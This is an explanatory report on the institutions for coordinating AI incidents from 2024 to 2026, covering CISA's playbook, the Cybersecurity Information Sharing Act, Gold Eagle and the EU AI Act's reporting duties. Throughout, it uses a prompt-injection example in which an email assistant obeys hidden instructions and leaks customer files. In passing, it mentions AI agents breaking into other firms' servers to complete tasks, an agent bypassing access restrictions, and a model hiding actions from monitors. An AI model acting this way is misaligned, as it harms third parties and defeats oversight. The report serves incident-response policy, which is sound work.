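# The first institutions for coordinating AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

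## What coordinating an AI incident involves, and who has begun to do it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or contributes to, harm or a security breach. To coordinate the response, somebody has to receive a report, work out what happened, warn others who run the same system and make sure a remedy reaches them. Aviation, nuclear power and computer security have had institutions for this for decades. Until 2024, AI had little beyond public databases of alleged incidents. Several bodies have since taken on parts of the work, including MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency; the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots; and California's Office of Emergency Services.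 AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are taking on a role too.

### The model from computer security

In November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, says in its history that the response was uncoordinated, with people duplicating one another's work and circulating conflicting fixes. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Scherlis and Squires, who had worked on the response, then urged the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create a team on duty around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was founded at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. In its public announcement a month later, DARPA (1988) said that computer systems had become so varied that no single organisation could keep enough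 expertise in house to meet every threat, a reason that also applies to AI. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, would therefore maintain a network of technical experts, site managers, officials, executives and investigators, and bring together those needed in each emergency.

A team on this model has seven functions. Suppose that a company's AI assistant reads an email, obeys an instruction hidden in the text and sends customer files to a stranger. The team takes in the company's report (intake) and decides how urgent it is compared with other reports (triage). Analysts establish how the hidden text got past the assistant's safeguards. The team warns other organisations that use the same assistant and coordinates a fix with the developer. Meanwhile, it helps the company contain the incident, for instance by advising it to cut off the assistant's access to files. Afterwards, it spreads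 the lessons through guidance and training. Few teams do all of this. The Software Engineering Institute (2021), the Carnegie Mellon centre that houses CERT/CC, advises teams that serve a single industry to start with a small set of services they can support well. It also says that a team can leave hands-on containment to its members and give them the information they need to limit the damage.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

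In the example above, the leak of customer files is the incident. If a mail filter had blocked the files, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The assistant's tendency to follow instructions in emails is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, noted that as of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition of an incident. They count near misses as incidents, and give the example of an AI system that produces a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms remove before it spreads. They prefer the word "issues" for faults that have not yet led to any event, because "vulnerability" in cybersecurity implies an outsider who might exploit it, and an AI system can do harm without one. The distinction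 between incidents and issues affects who can report them, since users or victims often notice an incident through its effects, while an issue that has not yet caused anything is found only if somebody tests for it.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A scheme that accepted only reports of serious harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

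### Attacks on AI, attacks by AI, and malfunctions

Which body is likely to handle an incident also depends on the kind of incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, separates incidents in which an AI system is harmed from those in which it causes harm. For attacks on AI, the slides use the definition from a playbook that CISA (2025) issued for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and foreign governments. The definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold, including theft of a model and poisoning of its training data. The other category covers misuse and malfunction, with examples ranging from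 a state that conducts cyber operations through accounts at an AI provider to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and to develop separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction that focus on national security and public safety.

A cyber agency is the obvious place for a developer to report a stolen model. It is less clear where to report an incident in which hackers use a developer's model to break into a bank. The bank can report the intrusion but may not know that AI was involved, while the developer has the account records and has not been breached itself. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, there is no intruder, and a cyber response team can do little. A regulator may be responsible for the case, or no institution may be.

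Wei and Heim attribute the split to different aims, since security protects an AI system from outsiders while safety keeps the system from harming them. Publishing details of a security flaw can help attackers, whereas learning from safety failures depends on sharing them widely. Wei and Heim concede that the boundary is not always clear in practice. If an AI agent breaks into another firm's servers to finish its assigned task, its developer sees a malfunction and the victim sees a cyberattack. The two firms may report it to different bodies, or each may leave the reporting to the other.

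### Passing information on without spreading it too far

Firms have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, since the details can embarrass them and help attackers. Response teams have two conventions that make sharing easier. The first is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), in which the source of a piece of information uses one of four labels to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. Under version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, RED information stays with the individuals who receive it, or with the people present at a meeting. Recipients may share AMBER information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. GREEN information may circulate within a community but not on public channels, and CLEAR information may go to anyone. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the source.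 FIRST does not present the labels as a formal classification scheme, and does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws.

Under the protocol, if the source of a GREEN message does not specify a community, recipients should assume the cybersecurity and defence community. This default is awkward for AI because it leaves out many of the people who study AI malfunctions.

The other convention, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, deals with the flaw itself. Whoever finds it tells the product's maker first, and the details are published only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the finder, the reporter, the vendor, the deployer who must install the fix and, in some cases, a coordinator who keeps them all in touch. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the default deadline is 45 days from the initial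 report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and it will publish later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the makers of products that depend on the flawed one, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes. It justifies publishing without a fix by arguing that frustrated researchers would otherwise release the details themselves to pressure the vendor into acting.

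All this assumes that the vendor can fix the product. That is a fair assumption for ordinary bugs in the software around a model, but Wei and Heim doubt that it holds for unsafe behaviour in the model itself, which is probabilistic and hard for developers to remove. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may still work some of the time on day 46, and publishing it would then give attackers something they can use.

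### Seven choices in the design of a reporting scheme

Sharing and reporting are different activities, although writers on AI often use the words interchangeably. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the same May workshop, describes sharing as an ongoing exchange of information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. Wei and Heim set out seven dimensions on which reporting schemes differ.

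| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments report; a company, a private database or a public body receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard (such as a dangerous capability), situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm event |
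| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential (only some trusted parties know the name) or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

Wei and Heim derived the seven dimensions by studying incident reporting in other industries. From eleven articles, they identified 22 safety-critical industries and kept the nine with public, well-documented reporting systems, at least two kinds of reporter and a purpose other than emergency response: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They searched the literature on these industries for recurring themes, then refined the themes until every reporting system could be placed on each dimension. They classified actual systems in seven of the nine industries, leaving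 out healthcare and workplace safety because reporting was too scattered among individual hospitals and employers. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting, only three covered all seven dimensions, 21 did not discuss anonymity and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory.

The case studies also suggest that a reporting system that works well in one industry may not work in another. NASA runs a reporting system for US aviation staff on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the reporters' names, the regulator can rarely use the reports for enforcement, and the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be just as reluctant to take part, because they compete hard and closely guard technical details.

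Another difficulty is that few schemes manage to serve both learning and accountability, because a firm that fears a fine has little reason to report its mistakes voluntarily. Separate schemes would avoid this conflict but make reporting more complicated. In US cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

The framework fits some of the new AI bodies better than others. Wei and Heim largely leave out security incidents, the subject of CISA's playbook, and they exclude systems whose main purpose is emergency response. Their dimensions therefore describe how reports come in and what the recipient may do with them, but are less useful for describing urgent warnings and containment, which CERT was created to handle.

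### The bodies, by date

| Date | Body | What began |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | MITRE | A voluntary exchange for AI incident reports |
| January 2025 | CISA | A playbook for voluntary sharing of AI security information through JCDC |
| August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | EU AI Office | A duty to report serious incidents, for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) |
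| 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A duty to report critical safety incidents, for developers of frontier AI |
| October 2026 | US federal government | Federal practices for AI incidents |

Mandatory reporting is recent. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, and California's was still a bill. China's rule, of August 2023, requires providers to report illegal content to the government, which differs considerably from what response teams mean by an incident. According to Raunak and Cihon, the US federal government also asked NIST, in the 2025 AI Action Plan, to include AI in the standards and frameworks of incident response teams. The request also covers NIST's AI safety institute, called CAISI until 2026 and CAISSI since.

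### What the evidence can prove

Founding documents and laws establish what information a coordinating body has committed to receive, from whom, and with what powers. CISA's playbook outlines what the agency will do with information it receives, but it does not show whether any company has sent the agency any.

Exercises and workshops are closer to practical use. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, for CISA's first AI tabletop exercise, a rehearsal in which participants talk through an invented incident. Such an exercise can reveal a missing contact or a disagreement over who takes the lead, but it is weak evidence of how the same companies would behave if their report might later be used in court. Wei and Heim found that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons people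 give for not reporting.

Reports to voluntary exchanges show that the exchanges are being used, but they are a poor guide to how many incidents occur, because people choose whether to report. In aviation, one study was able to estimate that 91 per cent of collisions with wildlife reached the regulator's systems. AI has no agreed definition of an incident and no full count to compare the reports with.

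The handling of real incidents in 2026 is the best test of whether anyone turns to these bodies under pressure. But the record depends on what the company or the recipient chooses to publish, so a missing notification may mean only that it was kept confidential. Operators of these channels could publish the number of reports they receive without identifying who made them, as NASA does for its aviation reporting system. With only a few large AI developers, though, even a count might reveal who reported.

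## CISA's playbook for sharing AI security information

On 14 January 2025, six days before a change of administration, CISA published a procedure for companies that want to report a security problem in an AI system. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Its main audience is members of the JCDC partnership, though anyone may send a report. According to CISA's announcement, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries shaped the text through two tabletop exercises. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Stability AI were among the companies that endorsed it. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency would update it regularly.

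The playbook is voluntary and imposes no duty to report, but companies must still meet any reporting duties they have by law.

### How a company makes a report

In the previous section, a company's AI assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in an email and sent customer files to a stranger. If that company belongs to JCDC, it can report the incident by emailing the partnership or filling in CISA's encrypted web form. CISA asks members who use the form to email a JCDC representative as well. Companies outside JCDC can also write to the partnership. CISA wants reports early because the root cause of an AI security problem is often hard to find, and it accepts incomplete ones. Partners can also share information when nothing has gone wrong, such as a trend they have noticed or research they are about to publish.

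The company has to choose a Traffic Light Protocol label that sets how widely its information may be shared. CISA follows the label, and within its limits may pass the information to other companies, federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners. A RED label would stop CISA from warning other customers of the same assistant unless the company agreed. With a GREEN label, a warning could circulate among security teams but not in public.

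CISA's checklist for the report has nine headings. The agency asks companies to describe the attacker's methods, where they can, using the terms of two MITRE catalogues. ATT&CK lists hacking techniques in general, and ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI. The right-hand column below applies the checklist to the email assistant.

| Heading | Examples of what CISA asks for | What the company could report |
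|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident, attempted attack or suspicious activity; first-hand or second-hand; level of confidence | A confirmed leak, which its own staff discovered |
| Detection | The attacker's way in, the method of detection, times, network addresses | An incoming email, an alert about outgoing files, the time of each |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws that attackers are exploiting; critical flaws that nobody is yet known to have exploited | The assistant's tendency to follow instructions in emails |
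| Affected AI systems | Model name, version, architecture and developer; any agent or third-party platform | The assistant's name and version, and its link to the file store |
| Affected users | Number and type of victims, information lost, severity of harm, outside systems the model could reach | The customers whose files leaked, and the other systems the assistant could open |
| Broader impact | Spread to other systems, effects on the business, suppliers and critical infrastructure | Any sign that the stranger used the files to enter customers' accounts |
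| Mitigation | Status and technique, such as going back to an earlier version of a model | The removal of the assistant's access to files |
| Attacker | Identity, methods, tools, attempts to cover tracks | The sender's address |
| Technical data | The attacker's prompt and the model's response; whether the attack is new | The hidden instruction and what the assistant did next |

Most of these questions would suit any company that hackers had broken into, but the ones about the model and the prompt are specific to AI. A customer that only uses the assistant may not know the model's architecture, so it would often need the developer's help to complete the report. The prompt is probably the most useful item for other companies, which can try it on their own assistants, but attackers could use it too. CISA asks companies to send unpublished demonstrations of an attack through its separate vulnerability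 disclosure page because they are sensitive. A prompt that works is itself a demonstration, so it is not obvious where a company should send it.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA combines the report with others, checks and analyses it, removes identifying details and adds information from other sources. Removing its name protects a company well if hundreds of others use the same AI assistant. It protects a developer less, because a warning that names the affected model also reveals who made it.

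CISA then decides whether to act on the information, a stage it calls enhanced coordination. It gives no fixed threshold, such as a number of victims, and decides as the situation develops. It can notify victims, tell other organisations how to detect the attack, publish an analysis, offer its services or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers, and can do several of these at once. In the example, it might circulate the wording of the hidden instruction so that other companies could search their mail for it, while trying to find out who else had received the email.

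The playbook covers most of what a computer emergency response team does, from receiving reports to issuing warnings. But all actions under it are voluntary, including CISA's. It doesn't entitle a company that sends a report to an analysis or even a reply.

### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. Because imminent danger is enough, some near misses qualify.

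Confidentiality is lost when outsiders see information they should not, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). One of the playbook's two case studies covers the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. In 2020 a security researcher discovered that a misconfigured server let anybody register an account and read the company's source code, which contained credentials for its cloud storage. If only the researcher gained access, the case was closer to a vulnerability than to an incident in the sense used here, though CISA's definition arguably covers it because it includes the word "imminently".

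Integrity is lost when somebody alters a system or its data. In the other case study, from December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. For several days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux received the malicious package, which sent files from their computers to the attacker. The remaining property, availability, is lost when an attacker sends a chatbot so many requests that nobody else can use it.

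Both case studies involved weaknesses in ordinary software around the AI, not in a model's behavior, and both had ordinary fixes. Clearview could close the server, and PyTorch's maintainers could replace the package. The email assistant would have been a harder example, because its developer may have no reliable way to stop it from following instructions in emails.

The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes searches under a warrant and attacks that a company pays testers to carry out on its own system. The phrase is harder to apply to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. If a company gives an agent full control of a database and the agent deletes it by mistake, the data is no longer available, but the agent had permission to delete it. The case for calling this an incident would be stronger if the agent had first bypassed a restriction on its access.

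The definition also limits which systems count. If hackers use a chatbot to plan a break-in at a bank, the break-in would not be an AI cybersecurity incident under the playbook, because the bank's servers are neither an AI system nor a product of one. CISA would still want to hear about it, as it would about any other break-in. The definition therefore fits attacks on AI much better than attacks by AI. The checklist does cover the attacker's tools, so a victim who knew that the hackers had used AI could mention it there.

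### Safety, fairness and ethics

CISA also excludes AI safety, by which it means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It says organisations should handle these risks under their own procedures. The playbook does not cover fairness or ethics either.

A single event can fall only partly within the playbook's scope. If someone tampers with the training data of a hospital's diagnostic model so that it overlooks tumours, the tampering is a matter for CISA, but the hospital would have to report the danger to patients elsewhere, for instance to a medical regulator. If the model overlooks tumours because its developer trained it badly, there is nothing to report under the playbook. The same is true of a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring tool that rejects women.

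CISA has good reason to stay out of medicine and employment law, where it has no expertise. The exclusion is harder to defend for AI agents that cause damage on computer networks without an attacker directing them. CISA's staff would understand the damage, but a company could reasonably conclude from the disclaimer that it should handle the matter itself.

### The law that protects companies

Companies that share information through JCDC rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is also abbreviated to CISA. The Act allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government, even where another law would prohibit it. Cyber threat indicators are details that help identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of an attacker's server. Defensive measures are ways of detecting or stopping an attack, such as a filter for malicious emails.

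As CISA explains, regulators may not use this information for enforcement against the company, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. The company does not give up legal privilege by sharing it, and its commercial secrets remain protected. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists further protections, including an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange this information with one another and immunity for monitoring their own systems. The Act therefore directly addresses the fear of liability that Wei and Heim described.

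To be protected from lawsuits over information it sends to the government, a company must also use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. A careful company would have its lawyers confirm that its channel qualifies before sending anything.

CISA says that the Act covers information about AI only if it qualifies as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The hidden instruction in the email would probably qualify, as would a filter that blocks it. The transcript of a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions would not, because no attack took place. Nor would a developer's finding that its own model can help to design a pathogen. The developer could still tell CISA about either, but without the Act's protection. CISA's disclaimer on safety therefore roughly matches the limits of the law, and changing the playbook alone would not protect companies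 that report malfunctions.

### Whether the Act is still in force

In early December 2026, the Act was in force but set to expire on 11 December. Congress originally enacted it for ten years and has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
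| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The February 2026 extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helped companies that had shared information during the lapses, though they could not have known at the time that Congress would protect them. The extension left the definitions and conditions unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

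It is unclear how much a lapse matters. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the lapse of autumn 2025 appeared to have had little effect on data sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, so a lapse with no expected renewal could have a larger effect. AI developers that have never reported an incident to CISA might also be more cautious than banks and telecommunications firms that have exchanged threat data for a decade.

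A longer extension has wide support but no clear route through the Senate. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the provision, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported. The provision would also add a definition of AI to the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. But the Senate had not started debating its own version of the bill after a procedural vote failed in July. Another obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

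The defence bill was still unfinished on 3 December, when Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) described a White House request for stopgap government funding until 31 March. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as almost inevitable, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that talks were still open. The September stopgap extended the Act, so the next one may too, though Akin's summary of the White House request does not mention an extension.

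### Little sign of use, and a smaller agency

There is no public record of a company reporting an incident under the playbook, or of CISA revising it as Easterly promised. No such case appears in CISA's own material on the playbook or in 2026 press coverage of the agency's staffing, its incident form, the 2015 Act or its newer projects. Companies may still have used the playbook, since CISA removes names from the information it receives and partners can restrict how it is shared. The clearest documented use is in Raunak and Cihon's slides, which adopt the playbook's definition for attacks on AI.

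CISA has meanwhile lost many of the people who would handle such reports. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest figure it had released by mid-2026, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. The acting director told Congress in March 2026 that the number had fallen further during a DHS shutdown. The administration then proposed eliminating 867 more positions, including 120 of the 145 in the programme that runs CISA's voluntary partnerships, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*.

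CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* draws on interviews with people who had worked for or with CISA, many of them anonymous. They said coordination with industry had suffered badly, and that organisations which used to turn to CISA were now going to industry alliances, consultants or other governments. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they came from people of both parties and fit the staffing figures.

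The White House recently changed direction, announcing on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. At a congressional hearing six days earlier, CISA was still said to have nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. These figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many people still work at JCDC, or whether any of them specialise in AI.

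CISA has also revised its general online incident form to help analysts recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to the same campaign, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. Organisations indicate whether malicious software, deception, hacking or an insider played a part, and the form borrows terms from ATT&CK. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, and those who sign in can track it afterwards. These changes make reports easier to compare, but the four categories come from conventional cybersecurity, so a company whose own AI agent had caused the damage would struggle to choose one.

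In July 2026 CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils in which government and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, discuss threats and exchange information. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes its role as giving structured advice to DHS, which is different from receiving incident reports and warning others within hours.

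### An information-sharing centre for AI

Firms in many industries exchange warnings about threats through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI, led by DHS. An AI-ISAC could let developers share information with one another, and might outlast changes in a government agency's priorities. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened.

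A proposal from August 2026 would go further by having the government treat AI as critical infrastructure, like energy or banking, with CISA as its lead agency (reported in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The aim is to protect models and data centres from cyberattacks that could spread to other industries. The designation would also give AI companies access to a range of federal services and settle which agency they should call about a cyberattack. It probably wouldn't help with malfunctions, given CISA's view of its remit.

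### Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds

The administration has put more visible effort into another problem, which is that advanced AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for such discoveries, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

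Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of banks and hospitals use, and another developer's model finds the same flaw the next day. Gold Eagle takes in both reports, checks that the flaw is real and merges the duplicates. An official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that engineers from industry and government then decide how urgent the flaw is and work on a repair. Gold Eagle discloses the flaw through VINCE, the Software Engineering Institute's platform for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Coordinated disclosure is decades old, and Gold Eagle mainly adds capacity to handle the volume of reports.

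Participation is voluntary, and the White House declined to name the companies involved. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that they include developers of open-source AI models. The national cyber director did not identify them either.

Gold Eagle handles software weaknesses found by AI, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Although AI companies take part, it is not a channel for AI incidents, so it would not cover the email assistant's leak or an agent's intrusion into another company. At most, a flaw in the software that surrounds a model might reach Gold Eagle in the same way as a flaw in any other program.

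Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the programme fundamentally at risk if the Act expired, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations had reason to stress the danger because they were lobbying for an extension, but the dependence is plausible, since companies that report flaws in other firms' software want protection from lawsuits.

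### The White House task force

By autumn 2026, some of the initiative had moved to an AI task force of presidential advisers. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible part in it. CISA was still absent a month later, when experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could have trouble dealing with critical infrastructure operators without the agency. Those operators already know CISA and report to it.

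The task force met on 12 November, after an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer and AI companies made a series of belated disclosures. According to the broadcaster CNA, an administration spokesperson said that members had discussed how to encourage critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI. They had also discussed how operators could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, the problem that the 2015 Act was meant to solve.

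Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the task force's vice-chair, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. These standards would include subjects that CISA excluded from its playbook. In the account of the meeting that CNA reported, the spokesperson did not say who would receive the reports, whether developers would have to file them, or what legal protection developers would have for information about a malfunction.

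## Legal duties to report: the EU AI Office and California

When the White House task force met in November 2026 to discuss national reporting standards, the EU and California already required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents, including some that don't involve a hacker.

Each duty falls on a small group of companies. The EU's applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the duty, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code by the non-profit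 Future of Life Institute. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, and its duty begins when a company starts training such a model.

### The EU duty and its definition of a serious incident

One clause of the AI Act sets out the EU duty. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break it. Models already on the market before August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

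The Act defines a serious incident in European Commission's *Article 3* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

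Several cases that fall outside CISA's playbook could qualify. A chatbot that encourages self-harm can seriously damage a person's health, and a hiring tool that rejects women may breach equality law. A diagnostic model that misses tumours because its developer trained it badly can lead to a patient's death. In each case, the duty under Article 55 would arise only if the product ran on a model with systemic risk.

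The email assistant from the earlier sections is harder to classify. It sent customer files to a stranger, which may breach data protection law. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, and if that law counts as one "intended to protect fundamental rights", even a modest leak could be a serious incident, because this part of the definition does not require the harm to be serious.

### Why the definition suits general-purpose models badly

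The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to companies that provide models. A single model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. If a small firm's email assistant leaks files, the firm and its customers will notice first, but the duty to report under Article 55 lies with the model's developer. The words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to connect the model to the leak. The developer still has to find out about the leak, and the firm may not know whether the model or its own software caused it.

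A more serious limitation is that the harm must already have happened. If an AI agent tries to break into a power company's network and a firewall stops it, the definition does not cover this near miss. It also does not cover a developer's discovery that its model can help design a pathogen, or that the model is hiding its actions from the people who monitor it. These discoveries may be more useful to other developers than accident reports, since there is still time to prevent the harm.

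The AI Office may learn of such behaviour in other ways. Article 55 also requires providers to test their models and reduce systemic risks, and companies that follow the code of practice report to the Office on how they do so. But those reports are not designed to alert the Office to a particular event.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, but the code of practice covers a model's whole life, including development. The difference matters when an unreleased model causes damage outside the laboratory during a test.

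Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition makes that plausible, because two agents could behave the same way while only one causes a listed harm.

### What the code of practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, at least until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way, and the deadlines below do not bind them.

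| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, whether by outsiders or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment; breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

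Companies have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can still spread while the company is writing its report. It is also harder to judge whether a chatbot caused a death that followed months of conversations with it.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company must report once it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm, even without proof. The Code allows delays in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define.

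Companies must also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the firms that build on their models how to report a problem. This partly makes up for developers' limited direct contact with the people their models affect.

After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. If a company learned on 1 March that its model had been involved in a serious cyberattack, it would have to report by 6 March and send updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 15 May, its final report would be due by 14 July. It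 would have to keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever was later.

Companies may add similar incidents to an existing report if those incidents occur within the reporting period and the companies meet the deadlines for the first one. Small companies may be able to comply in simpler ways, and the Code allows for exempting them from some reporting.

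The duty to report cybersecurity breaches is open to dispute, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other reading of the Code. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred until somebody used them to cause one of the listed harms. The Commission could reply that the weights are valuable property, or that the Code expressly names their theft. A signatory could avoid the argument by reporting within five days.

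### The form for reporting

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow the Code's list of information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The right-hand column below applies the fields to an example from the first section, in which an AI agent breaks into another firm's servers to finish its assigned task.

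| Field | Due | What the developer could report |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, or best estimates | Initial report | The first and last times the agent entered the servers |
| Harm, and the victim or affected group | Initial report | The files the agent copied and the firm that owned them |
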